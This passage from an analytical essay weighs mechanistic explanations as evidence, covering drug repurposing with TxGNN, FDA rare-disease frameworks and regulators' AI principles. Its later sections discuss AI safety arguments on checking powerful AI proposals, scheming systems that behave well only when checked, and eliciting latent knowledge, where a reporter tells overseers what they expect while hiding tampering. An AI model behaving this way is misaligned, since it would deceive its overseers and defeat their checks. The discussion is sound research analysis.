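The closest of these experiments to the chemists' situation involved TxGNN, a system for drug repurposing. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, trained it on a knowledge graph with about 8 million links between drugs, genes, diseases and other items. TxGNN ranks existing drugs for 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. For diseases with little data, it uses information from similar ones. A second program, the Explainer, scores the importance of each link from 0 to 1 and shows the user a path of important links from the drug to the disease.

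Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were right. With explanations, their accuracy rose by 46% and their confidence by 49%. They also took longer, which suggests that they thought about the explanations rather than just accepting them. Eleven of the 12 reviewers found the predictions and explanations valuable, and eight said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations.

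This is encouraging, but the overall figure for accuracy doesn't show that the experts got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Since three quarters of the predictions were right, anyone who accepted more of them would usually score higher. Suppose that the experts, in an invented case, accepted half of the right predictions and half of the wrong ones when they had no explanation. They would be right 50% of the time. If the explanations then led them to accept 96% of both, they would be right

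0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.73

or 73% of the time. That is also a rise of 46%, and it comes from experts who can't distinguish right from wrong predictions at all. To rule this out, one would need to know how the experts did on the four wrong predictions alone. Four wrong predictions and 12 experts would in any case give only a rough answer, and 192 judgments are few for the whole study.

The mix of right and wrong predictions also matters because failures usually far outnumber successes among new drug candidates. A habit of accepting well-explained predictions would raise reviewers' accuracy in a test where 12 of 16 predictions are right, but lower it in a laboratory where 12 of 600 are.

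Huang and colleagues also examined three predictions for rare diseases and concluded that the explanations agreed with medical evidence. One prediction was that zolpidem, a sleeping pill, could treat Kleefstra syndrome, a genetic condition that can delay speech and cause autism. The explanation linked the drug to the gene GABRG2 and to autism. Although a sedative seemed a strange choice for children whose brains are underactive, Huang and colleagues cited as support reports that zolpidem can temporarily rouse people with severe brain injuries.

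TxGNN's suggestion of zolpidem for autism may turn out to be good. But the lines in the graph have no direction, and a link between a gene and autism doesn't show whether a drug that acts on the gene would help or harm. The same path would also fit a warning against zolpidem. The reports are independent of TxGNN, but Huang and colleagues collected them after seeing the prediction, and people who search that way may overlook evidence against it.

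Bertl and Sinno want every repurposing prediction to come with a chain of this kind. They distinguish mechanistic plausibility, which is agreement with known biology, from experimental validation. Experts can judge a chain's plausibility, and their knowledge should make them better than laypeople at rejecting explanations that contradict established facts. But judging by plausibility would also count against a true mechanism that is new.

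A different kind of test avoids relying on anyone's judgment. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* compares a system's explanations with DrugMechDB, a collection of 4,846 hand-compiled explanations. The researchers used 464 of the shorter ones and had to adapt some because their own graph lacked the necessary links. This comparison can show whether a system recovers known mechanisms, but not whether it is right about a new one or whether a reader would notice if it were wrong.

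### From ordinary readers to experts

Most of the evidence comes from people recruited online and paid a few dollars to judge short items outside their own field. They had little relevant knowledge and little reason to spend ten minutes on one question. A chemist deciding how to spend weeks of work has the knowledge and a reason to take the time, and the maze study suggests that higher stakes make people more careful. So the exact figures, such as the 35% in the Wikipedia experiment, probably don't apply to expert reviewers.

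The general pattern may carry over better. In the headline experiment, people who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were not clearly better protected against false explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a false explanation, by 0.18 points. This may be overconfidence, but the experiment didn't test what participants knew, and they rated their own knowledge after seeing the AI system's feedback, so a persuasive explanation could have made them feel better informed.

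In a stronger example from medicine, many cardiologists prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats based on an explanation whose last step was untested. They were experts and their patients' lives were at stake, yet a reader with no medical knowledge could have found the gap.

A laboratory can test how well its reviewers judge explanations. The chemists could take 200 molecules they have already tested, 50 of which worked, and ask the system to explain why each one should block its enzyme. Colleagues who don't know the results would then mark the explanations they find convincing. If they mark 45 of the 50 that worked and 120 of the 150 that failed, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 over 0.8, or about 1.1, and the explanations are hardly worth reading. If they mark 45 and 15, the ratio is 9, and the explanations are very useful. For the test to be reliable, the system must not have seen the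 results, and the old molecules should resemble the new ones.

### Whether the model used the reason it gives

Readers might also want to know whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. In the main experiment it didn't, because the researchers chose the verdict and GPT-3 then produced reasons for it. ChatGPT similarly produced arguments for and against the same claim from the same Wikipedia passages, though it sometimes agreed with the claim when asked to refute it, which readers took as a useful clue. A model that can write a fluent case for either answer may not have reached its answer through the reasoning it gives.

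When the model gives its own answer, someone has to test whether it used the stated reason. The usual test is to change that reason and see whether the answer changes. The chemists could do this by entering an enzyme with a ruined pocket. They could also leave the chemistry alone and add a false note to the molecule's record calling it a well-known antibiotic. If the score jumps but the explanation still mentions only the pocket, it has left out something that affected the score.

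Huang and colleagues did a test of this kind on TxGNN. With the whole graph, its predictions scored 0.890 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they kept only the lines that the Explainer rated above 0.5, about 15% of them, the score was 0.886. When they removed those lines instead, it fell to 0.628. The Explainer had therefore found the part of the graph that the predictions depend on.

That is good evidence of faithfulness, but for a much larger explanation than the one the experts saw. Fifteen percent of 8 million lines is about 1.2 million, while an expert reads a path with a handful of steps. Schuster and Boge point out that the most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description, which nobody could follow, and that every simplification leaves out part of what the network does. They think a person debugging a model needs more of the detail, while a person deciding whether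 to accept one prediction generally does better with a shorter explanation.

Even if a path accurately shows what the network used, it need not describe a mechanism. For a rare disease in which the body retains too much water, TxGNN suggested amyl nitrite, a drug that widens blood vessels. The path ran from the disease to a gene called AVPR2, then to congestive heart failure, then to another gene, NPR1, and finally to the drug. Heart failure is in the path because researchers have linked both genes to it, but a patient with the rare disease need not have heart failure, so it is not a step by which the drug would work. Huang and colleagues supplied the missing biology themselves, pointing out that greater NPR1 activity makes the body excrete more water and could offset the fault in AVPR2. That mechanism is still a testable human conjecture.

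For this reason, tests of faithfulness matter more for explanations of a model's reasoning than for explanations of a design. An experiment on the altered enzyme tests the stated mechanism even if that mechanism played no part in the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show what the model's other scores depend on.

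## Does a checked mechanism reduce the number of experiments?

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 designs and 10% of them would work. A team that tests them in random order needs ten tests, on average, for each success. Suppose the team first checks the mechanism stated for each design, and the check passes 80% of the designs that work and 20% of those that fail. That leaves 80 designs that work and 180 that don't. About 31% of these 260 work, so the team needs an average of 3.25 tests per success.

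The check also discards 20 designs that would have worked, a fifth of the good ones. Some may work by a different mechanism than the one stated, as Semmelweis's hand-washing did. Losing them hardly matters to a team whose system can propose another thousand designs overnight, but it matters a lot when a disease has only three candidate drugs.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs work, and the only check is whether reviewers find the explanation persuasive, which they do for 90% of designs whether they work or not. Then 90 good designs and 810 bad ones go forward. The team still needs ten tests per success on average, and it has lost ten good designs and the time it spent reading explanations.

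The likelihood ratio is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. If p is the share of designs that work and L is the likelihood ratio of the check,

tests per success = 1 + (1 − p)/(p·L)

| Likelihood ratio of the check | Tests per success if 10% of designs work | Tests per success if 1% work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.3 | 7.9 | 77 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 26 |
| 9 | 2 | 12 |

Si and colleagues' readers achieved a ratio of about 1.3 with ChatGPT's explanations. Even a ratio that low saves 23 tests per success when only 1% of designs work.

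The ratio has to hold among the designs the model has already picked. If the chemists' model gives high scores to molecules that fit the enzyme's pocket, then nearly every high-scoring molecule, including the ones that fail, will come with a true statement that it fits the pocket. Checking the fit again would add almost nothing, so the check has to use information that the score did not.

Programs that search for mechanisms can have the same biases as a scoring model. Bertl and Sinno mention MARS, a system that combines a trained network with logical rules to predict how drugs act. It can take shortcuts, such as favouring drugs with many recorded connections, unless its designers enforce the biological constraints carefully. A much-studied drug would then get a plausible-looking mechanism whether or not the drug worked.

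A useful check also doesn't have to be a mechanism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers looked for existing drugs whose targets lie close, in a network of interacting proteins, to the proteins involved in the disease. They found 16 candidates and three combinations, and later experiments or clinical evidence supported several of them. Closeness in a network is not a causal path. But nobody can calculate the check's likelihood ratio without knowing how many drugs picked at random would have done as well.

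### What the check costs

Let c be the cost of one check as a fraction of the cost of one test, and let s and f be the shares of working and failing designs that pass. The check pays for itself only if

c < (1 − p)(s − f)

In the first case the limit is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.54. If a check costs more than about half as much as a test, the team would do better to test everything. For the explanation that passes 90% of both kinds, the limit is zero, so even ten minutes of reading per design is wasted.

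The chemists' best check can't help them decide which twenty molecules to make. To find out whether a molecule grips the named amino acid, they have to make it and test it on an altered enzyme. Making it takes weeks, and testing it on the ordinary enzyme as well takes little extra work. The check may still help later, when they have several working blockers and must choose one for animal studies, which cost far more than another enzyme test.

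The chemists can also check the mechanism without making a molecule, by deleting the gene for the enzyme and seeing whether the bacterium still grows. If it grows just as well, blocking the enzyme probably won't kill it, and one experiment has saved them from making twenty molecules. The experiment doesn't show which molecule to make, and it could mislead them if the bacterium needs the enzyme in a patient but not in a dish.

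For human diseases, natural genetic variation sometimes provides a similar experiment. The protein PCSK9 makes the liver worse at clearing LDL cholesterol from the blood. People born with gene variants that disable it have low cholesterol and less heart disease. Researchers therefore had evidence about the last link in the chain, from target to clinical outcome, before anyone had a drug. Drugs that block PCSK9 later reduced heart attacks in a large randomised trial.

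The drugs in the heart rhythm trial had no such support, because doctors had no group of people who had by chance inherited protection from the extra beats. Genetic evidence can also count against a target. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, but inherited variants that mainly raise HDL do not seem to protect against heart attacks, and several drugs that raised HDL failed in trials.

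Genetic evidence is attractive because it often already exists and applies to every drug aimed at the same target. But it reflects a lifelong change in one protein rather than the effect of a pill started at sixty, and it doesn't show what else the pill might do. The makers of PCSK9 drugs still had to run the large trial.

### One trial instead of ten

The clearest savings come when a mechanism lets people carry a result from a case they have tested to cases they have not. Drug interactions are a good example. Many drugs leave the body because an enzyme in the liver breaks them down, and a second drug that blocks the enzyme makes the first one build up. If the enzyme normally handles a share m of the clearance, and the second drug leaves a fraction r of the enzyme's activity, the patient's total exposure to the first drug rises by a factor of

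1/(m·r + 1 − m)

Suppose a company gives volunteers its drug with a blocker that leaves almost no activity, and exposure rises tenfold. Then m is 0.9. For a weaker blocker that leaves half the activity, the equation gives 1/(0.45 + 0.1), or about 1.8 times the normal exposure. For one that leaves a fifth, it gives about 3.6 times. The company could test one or two of these predictions and rely on the equation for the others.

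Simulations built on this idea add details such as how fast blood flows through the liver and how much of the drug the gut absorbs. Drug regulators accept these simulations in place of some trials. For example, the prescribing information for the cancer drug ibrutinib gave a measured effect for one strong blocker of the enzyme that clears the drug and simulated effects for two moderate blockers.

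The equation gives the wrong answer if the second drug has an effect the equation omits. Suppose the second drug is a strong blocker that leaves 5% of the enzyme's activity. The equation then predicts about 7 times the normal exposure to the first drug. If the blocker also shuts the other route by which the first drug leaves the body, the true exposure is about 22 times normal. A team would expect this if it had measured how the second drug affects both routes, but not if it had only the first trial's result.

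### The FDA's plausible mechanism framework

Some diseases are too rare for an ordinary trial. A baby known as KJ had one, CPS1 deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets toxic ammonia build up in the blood. His doctors treated him with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. Such therapies use a protein that alters DNA and a guide RNA, a short molecule that leads the protein to a matching stretch of the genome. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*, the team had shown that the therapy edited 42% of liver cells in mice.

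Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then leaders of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, used the case in November 2025 to argue for a new approach to such treatments. The agency set out the approach in a draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (February 2026). It covers therapies that act on the root cause of severe diseases that affect so few patients that a randomised trial typically isn't feasible. A company has to do the following.

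1. Identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality with a clear connection to the disease.
2. Develop a therapy that acts on that abnormality or on something close to it in the chain of causes.
3. Rely on good knowledge of how the disease progresses in untreated patients, which the FDA calls its natural history.
4. Confirm that the therapy reached and changed its target.
5. Show that patients did better.

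A company that meets the first four conditions must still meet the fifth by showing that the therapy helps, but the mechanism replaces some of the usual ways of getting that evidence. The FDA expects the first study in humans to be the main evidence for approval, whereas a company would normally run several trials in sequence. Untreated patients from the past may serve as the control group. Laboratory proof that the therapy hits its target can serve as "confirmatory evidence" alongside that study.

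The FDA says companies must still meet the same legal standard, which requires substantial evidence that a treatment works and enough information to conclude that it is safe. It warns that results from a small study must be strong enough to rule out chance, and it asks companies to set their measurements and analysis plans in advance. It also recommends showing that the patient's mutation contributes to the disease before treating anyone.

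The condition about untreated patients may do more than the mechanism to reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a treated child improves by an amount that 80% of children would reach if the therapy works, but only 2% would reach untreated. That improvement has a likelihood ratio of 40, provided nobody picked the child out because the treatment had gone well. If 40% of untreated children would improve as much, the ratio is only 2, and even an excellent account of the mechanism would not make the improvement more informative.

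At the launch, Makary said that doctors can learn from single patients, and that an amazing result in one of them "is a type of evidence", according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway for ultra-rare disease therapies*. He is right if the patient would otherwise almost certainly have got worse. Cardiologists in the 1980s were also impressed when their patients' extra heartbeats disappeared. Their drugs would not have met the first condition, read strictly, though the doctors might well have thought they did.

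Some of the missing experiments are also postponed until after approval. Because so few people will have taken these therapies by then, the FDA may require companies to keep collecting data on safety and on whether the benefit fades. According to Fierce Biotech, a senior official told reporters that the agency may withdraw a product if the follow-up results are disappointing.

### What a mechanism is worth beside a second trial

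The FDA has traditionally expected two adequate and well-controlled trials of a new drug. A 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, and it has often done so for cancer and rare diseases. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) reports that about half of the drugs approved in the previous year relied on a single late-stage trial. In February 2026 Makary and Prasad announced in a journal article that one trial would become the default for all drugs, including those for common diseases.

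They kept some exceptions. The FDA may still ask for two trials if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action", or if the first trial measured only a short-term or stand-in outcome or had some other weakness. So a clear mechanism could directly save a company a second trial.

Is that a fair exchange? Conventionally, a drug that does nothing has about a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, and companies design trials so that a drug that works has perhaps a 90% chance. Passing one trial therefore has a likelihood ratio of 36. About one in ten drugs that enter development wins approval, so I use 10% as the chance that a drug works before any trial in people.

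| Evidence | Chance that the drug works |
|---|---|
| No trial | 10% |
| One successful trial | 80% |
| One successful trial and a mechanism check with a ratio of 4 | 94% |
| Two successful trials | 99% |

The mechanism check would also need a ratio of 36 to provide as much evidence as the second trial. A laboratory test showing that a drug binds its target is unlikely to come close, because many drugs bind their targets but don't help patients. A ratio that high is believable for a therapy that restores a known faulty gene to its normal sequence.

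The table somewhat understates the value of a mechanism check, because it assumes that the second trial is independent of the first. If both trials use the same misleading outcome or leave out the same kinds of patients, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. A mechanism check usually has different weaknesses. A drug with good earlier trials also starts well above 10%, so a second trial adds less.

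The policy is uncertain. The journal article is not formal guidance, and Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA's existing guidance and regulations reflect an expectation of two trials. Makary and Prasad left the agency in the spring of 2026, according to BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*, though their successors have continued the work on rare diseases.

### Objections to the framework

Critics disagree about whether the plausible mechanism framework is too loose or too strict. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, who work on law, medicine and ethics, support it for treatments designed for one or a few patients. In their comment to the FDA, published by Penn LDI as *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they warn against extending it in ways that would inappropriately lower the agency's standards. The FDA's draft requires a company to justify the lack of a randomised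 trial, but the agency's leaders have said publicly that the framework could also apply to common diseases.

That worry seems justified. Common diseases have enough patients for randomised trials and rarely have a single known cause or a predictable course. Plausible mechanisms are easiest to find in cases like heart disease, where they have misled doctors before.

Patient groups worry instead that the FDA's framework could exclude patients. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*, several told the agency that "well-characterized natural history" is a vague requirement that many rare diseases could not meet. The Muscular Dystrophy Association observed that natural history records often don't exist for the rarest diseases, whose patients stand to gain most from the framework. The National Organization for Rare Disorders wanted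 the FDA to let patients serve as their own controls. Other groups asked about treatments that only slow a disease.

These are real difficulties for patients, but the FDA can't remove them by relaxing the requirement. Comparing a patient with their own past works well if the disease never improves by itself. If nobody knows whether it can, or how quickly it usually gets worse, researchers can't tell whether a treatment has slowed the decline, however well they understand the gene.

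The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) doubts whether the FDA will use the flexibility it has given itself. Over the previous year, the agency had turned down several gene therapies and other rare-disease treatments whose evidence relied on comparisons with untreated patients, and asked for randomised trials instead.

Supporters make a stronger claim than the draft does. In comments reported by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, one group of experts argues that "biological understanding itself has evidentiary value". The calculations above partly support this claim. Understanding is evidence to the extent that people have tested it and would have expected a different result had it been wrong.

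### From one mutation to the next

Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said at the launch that a disease with 100 mutations would no longer require 100 clinical trials. The reason for this hope is that a gene editor's protein, and the fatty particle that carries it to the liver, can stay the same from patient to patient. Only the guide RNA has to change to match a new mutation. Phenylketonuria, in which the body cannot properly break down an amino acid in food, can result from hundreds of mutations in a single gene.

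In October 2026 the FDA published a second draft on this point, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), open for comment until 27 November. It applies to diseases caused by known mutations in a single gene, where every version of the therapy is meant to produce the same editing result. A company defines in advance which parts of its product may vary and by how much, and the FDA calls these limits the "individualized feature space".

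After approval, the company could usually add a version without a new clinical study if its laboratory data fall within the limits. According to Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026), a law firm's summary, this applies where the relationship between the laboratory data and patients' results is well understood and predictable. Otherwise, the FDA expects clinical data.

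To show that the relationship is predictable, a company could compare laboratory and clinical results for the versions it has already tested. But if it has treated patients with ten versions, and the laboratory results correctly predicted all ten outcomes, the true rate of wrong predictions could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence, on that record alone. To get the limit below 5%, the company would need 59 versions without a wrong prediction, and a rare disease may not have 59 patients to treat.

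The rest of the confidence has to come from the mechanism. The ten versions share a particle, an editing protein and a final DNA sequence, so the eleventh could differ from them in only a few ways. The company can therefore use the mechanism to judge how closely its past cases resemble the new one. The mechanism is more useful for this than for proving that a treatment works, because the clinical results from the first ten versions have already shown this for the therapy as a whole.

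It also shows which experiments the company can't skip. A guide can lead the editor to the wrong place if another stretch of DNA looks similar. Guides are about 20 letters long. A random sequence as long as both strands of the human genome would be unlikely to contain an exact second match, but it would contain about 180 places that differ from the guide in three letters or fewer. (Editors have further requirements that rule out most of these, and the real genome isn't random.) Changing the guide changes the list of places, so each new guide needs its own safety tests.

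The draft reflects this. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a summary by a Michigan industry association, says that developers would have to assess unintended edits for each combination of guide and editor, and that widening the limits would need further review. It also notes that the draft does not establish that laboratory findings predict patient outcomes. Each company has to show that for its own product.

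The industry makes a similar distinction. BioSpace's *Reusing data could cut R&D costs and greatly increase gene editing’s reach* describes a guide to reusing data between therapies, published by the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. In the article, John Evans, the head of Beam Therapeutics, says that a given particle will cause the same short-term toxicity whatever mutation the therapy targets, so nobody needs to repeat that study. But the alliance accepts that the biology of a new guide RNA can't be assumed from the first product. Beam has a commercial interest in fewer studies because it is developing a phenylketonuria treatment for several mutations. In a related draft from June, the FDA (2026) asked companies to justify scientifically why older data apply to the new product.

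These conditions apply no matter who or what designed the guide. If an AI system proposed one for a patient's mutation, the company would still need laboratory evidence of editing and a search for unintended edits. Nobody would need to know why the system chose that guide, because the mechanism that matters is how the therapy works, and people had already checked that on earlier patients. Earlier results would not provide the same support for an unusual new enzyme that blocks no known target.

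### What regulators ask of AI models

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA have also issued joint principles on AI, set out in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The text never mentions a drug's mechanism, so it does not support Bertl and Sinno's claim that the principles rule out predictions without a mechanism.

The seventh of the ten principles is that developers should use suitable data, "considering interpretability, explainability, and predictive performance". The eighth calls for testing the complete system, including the people who use it, and validating its predictive performance. The tenth calls for plain-language information about a model's purpose, performance, limitations, data and updates, and its "interpretability or explainability". The word "uncertainty" does not appear in the principles either, although Bertl and Sinno say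 that they explicitly call for information about it.

In this document, explainability is about the model, so describing what a network's scores depend on would seem to be enough, even if that didn't explain the chemistry.

The FDA's own draft guidance on AI, from January 2025, takes a similar approach but asks for more detail. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* (2025), it has seven steps. A company states the question, describes the model's role in answering it, rates the risk, plans tests of whether the model is credible for that role, carries them out, documents them, and decides whether the result is good enough.

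The risk rating combines how much the decision depends on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a company uses a network to predict that its drug won't damage the liver. If the company also runs the usual animal study, the decision depends little on the network, and modest evidence is enough to justify using it. If the company wants to skip the animal study and rely on the network instead, the decision depends heavily on the network and an error could hurt people, so the company would need much stronger evidence.

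According to Faegre Drinker, the FDA wants to understand how a model reaches its conclusions and considers this difficult for complex models. But if a company can't show that its model is credible enough, one remedy is to reduce the model's influence, usually by adding evidence from another source. In the liver example, the obvious source is the animal study the company had hoped to skip.

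## Designs that cannot be tested before use

When the chemists doubt an explanation, they can test the molecule on bacteria in a dish, then on mice, then on a few volunteers, and stop as soon as something goes wrong. Some designs cannot be fully tested before they are used. Suppose an AI system proposes a new particle that aircraft would spread in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Engineers can study the particle in a chamber and release a few kilograms of it. But its effect on the rains over India depends on how the whole atmosphere responds over several years, and people could observe that only by spreading the particle around the world.

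If a design cannot be tested before use, an explanation would have to provide most of the evidence that experiments provide for the enzyme blocker, and believing a false explanation would do far more harm than wasting a few weeks in a laboratory.

AI safety researchers have studied this problem because they expect to face it with AI systems themselves. A very capable system might propose a method for keeping even more capable systems under human control. People could try the method on weaker systems, but only a test on a system able to escape control would show whether it works. What people can safely ask of the first very capable systems therefore depends on what they can check. If they can check a proposal, they can use it even if they distrust the system that made it. Otherwise, they need good reasons to trust the system.

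### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no AI proposal powerful enough to matter would be checkable. The argument is part of a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, which appears on the website of MIRI, the research institute he helped found.

1. Above some level of ability, a system with the wrong goals could kill everyone, so people could not learn from that failure and try again.
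2. Within a few years of the first such system, several other groups will be able to build one. The first group therefore has to use its system for something big enough to stop the others. Yudkowsky's example is destroying every graphics processor, the kind of chip that AI systems run on. He does not recommend this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power needed.
3. Nobody can do anything on that scale today, so the plan would have to rely on facts that the system has discovered and people do not know.
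4. People who lack those facts cannot work out everything the plan would do.
5. So there is no plan that could save the world and that people could also make safe by checking it first.

He adds that a system that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive the people checking them. A design can also be baffling without any deceit. His example is someone in the thirteenth century who is shown the plans of an air conditioner and cannot tell from them why the air comes out cold.

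The argument moves too quickly from not knowing a fact to not being able to check it. A medieval craftsman could not have invented the air conditioner, but a teacher could show him the principle one step at a time. The craftsman could pump air into a vessel until it grew warm, stand the vessel in a stream, then let the air out and feel that it was cold. He could do all this without the finished machine, and he would get much more from an explanation of the mechanism than from the plans.

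He would still not learn everything the machine does. From about 1930, manufacturers filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither poisonous nor flammable. Engineers understood well how these gases cooled food. The warning that the gases would drift up and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light came only in 1974, from Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland. This history supports Yudkowsky's fourth step, and it involved no AI system or deceit. But governments had time to agree on a ban, so his argument also depends heavily on its first step, that nobody survives the failure.

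Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing a billion people, and he thinks researchers could solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries.

### Whether checking is easier than inventing

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks researchers can learn beforehand by studying failures on a small scale, including systems that deceive their trainers. He also thinks no single act has to save the world, because AI systems could lower the risk through many smaller contributions, such as safety research or convincing demonstrations of the danger. He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how hard checking is, because in almost every field of research, checking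 a result is much easier than producing one.

Ordinary experience supports him. Far more people can tell whether a new chip is fast than can design one. But they tell by running programs on it, and many of the best examples of this kind also rely on experiments. They are weaker evidence about a particle that nobody can test at full scale.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that checking is easier than inventing only for problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that prints a single word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Finding out whether it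 halts would mean settling a question that has been open for more than 250 years.

Christiano answers that a customer who receives such a program can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. This is a good answer, and it applies to designs as well. People need to be able to check only the designs they accept, not every possible one. Wentworth objects that a dishonest supplier would look for a program that seems obviously fine but is not.

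Christiano points out that other AI systems could look for the trick, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once found. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method fails. The case supports both sides, since experts took eleven years to find the error but could then confirm it quickly. If a design's first use is its only test, its flaws have to be found before that use, and eleven years may be too long to wait.

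Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to this one question in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He thinks that most things in his house are worse than they need to be in ways that buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. People who delegate safety research to AI systems would have the same trouble, because they don't know what to look for. In one of his examples, 100 workers each make a part for an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and the product fails if any part does. If each part has a 99% chance of being right, the launch has about a 37% chance of succeeding. After a failure, nobody can easily tell whose part was wrong. (Wentworth still gives delegation a significant chance of working, though he doesn't expect it to.)

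Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides research into three kinds, which is more useful than a general rule about checking. In some work, researchers can measure progress with a single number. In ordinary science, they interpret results, but experiments and mathematical proofs settle many disputes. In what he calls conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue about an answer, and they often keep disagreeing. He is fairly optimistic about handing over the first two kinds to AI systems and worried about conceptual work. An abstract theory need not be conceptual in his sense. Einstein's relativity was a great change in ideas, but astronomers could test its predictions.

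Most of the case for the reflecting particle would be ordinary science. Chemists can test whether the particle reacts with ozone. Climate scientists can test whether their models reproduce the cooling of about half a degree that followed the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. But somebody would still have to judge whether these results together show that it is safe to spread the particle for decades, and that judgement is conceptual. Carlsmith makes the same point about the overall argument that an AI system is safe, which has to combine many kinds of evidence.

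Carlsmith also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because competent professors wrote it. With an untestable design, people would have to rely more on evidence about the process, such as how the system behaves on problems with known answers. That evidence is much weaker if the system is scheming, meaning it seeks power and hides this from its developers, because it could behave well whenever it expected someone to check. He would limit a scheming system to work that people can check very thoroughly, and use that work to build better ways of detecting scheming.

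### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI system may know that its own design has a flaw. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond.

1. An AI system operates the vault's locks and defences. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions.
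2. It carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.
3. Some sequences look good only because somebody has tampered with the camera. The system must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not predict the picture correctly.
4. The developers therefore add a "reporter", an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

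However, two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
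| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training can include only cases like those in the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answer. It may even favour the simulator, which copies human judgement. If people label 10,000 cases and make predictable mistakes in 100, the honest reporter matches 9,900 labels, while the simulator can match all 10,000.

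A human simulator would be especially misleading about the particle. If people asked it whether the rains would fail, it would give the answer climate scientists would reach from the evidence they had. People would learn nothing new but would think a better-informed system had confirmed their view. The answer would be equally persuasive whether or not the design was safe, so its likelihood ratio would be 1.

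The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one attempt to tell the reporters apart. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a dishonest reporter could also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that would fit the video.

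*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system thinks most probable. It proves three results about systems that do as well as possible at what their training rewards.

- If a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are always the correct ones. Rewarding correct answers then rewards honesty.
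- If the people marking the answers make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every such system ends up giving the marker's answer instead of the honest one.
- Even if the marking is perfect throughout training, the result may be a system that copies the marker. This holds whenever the marker would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method has no preference between equally capable systems.

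The third result shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. An honest reporter might be simpler for a network to learn, in which case training would often find it. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system think about the world in terms of the same variables, which probably makes their version easier than the real problem. Their theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the system instead of only at its answers, and they suggest trying feedback from interpretability tools.

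There is some evidence that models contain the information such tools look for. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Burns and colleagues that found, without using labelled answers, patterns in language models' internal numbers that track whether a statement is true. The 2026 paper proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it each time how good the evaluator is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. This assumes that the model will extend the pattern beyond the best evaluator used in training. It might instead learn to imitate someone slightly more careful than that evaluator, and the camera could fool that person too.

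### Debate

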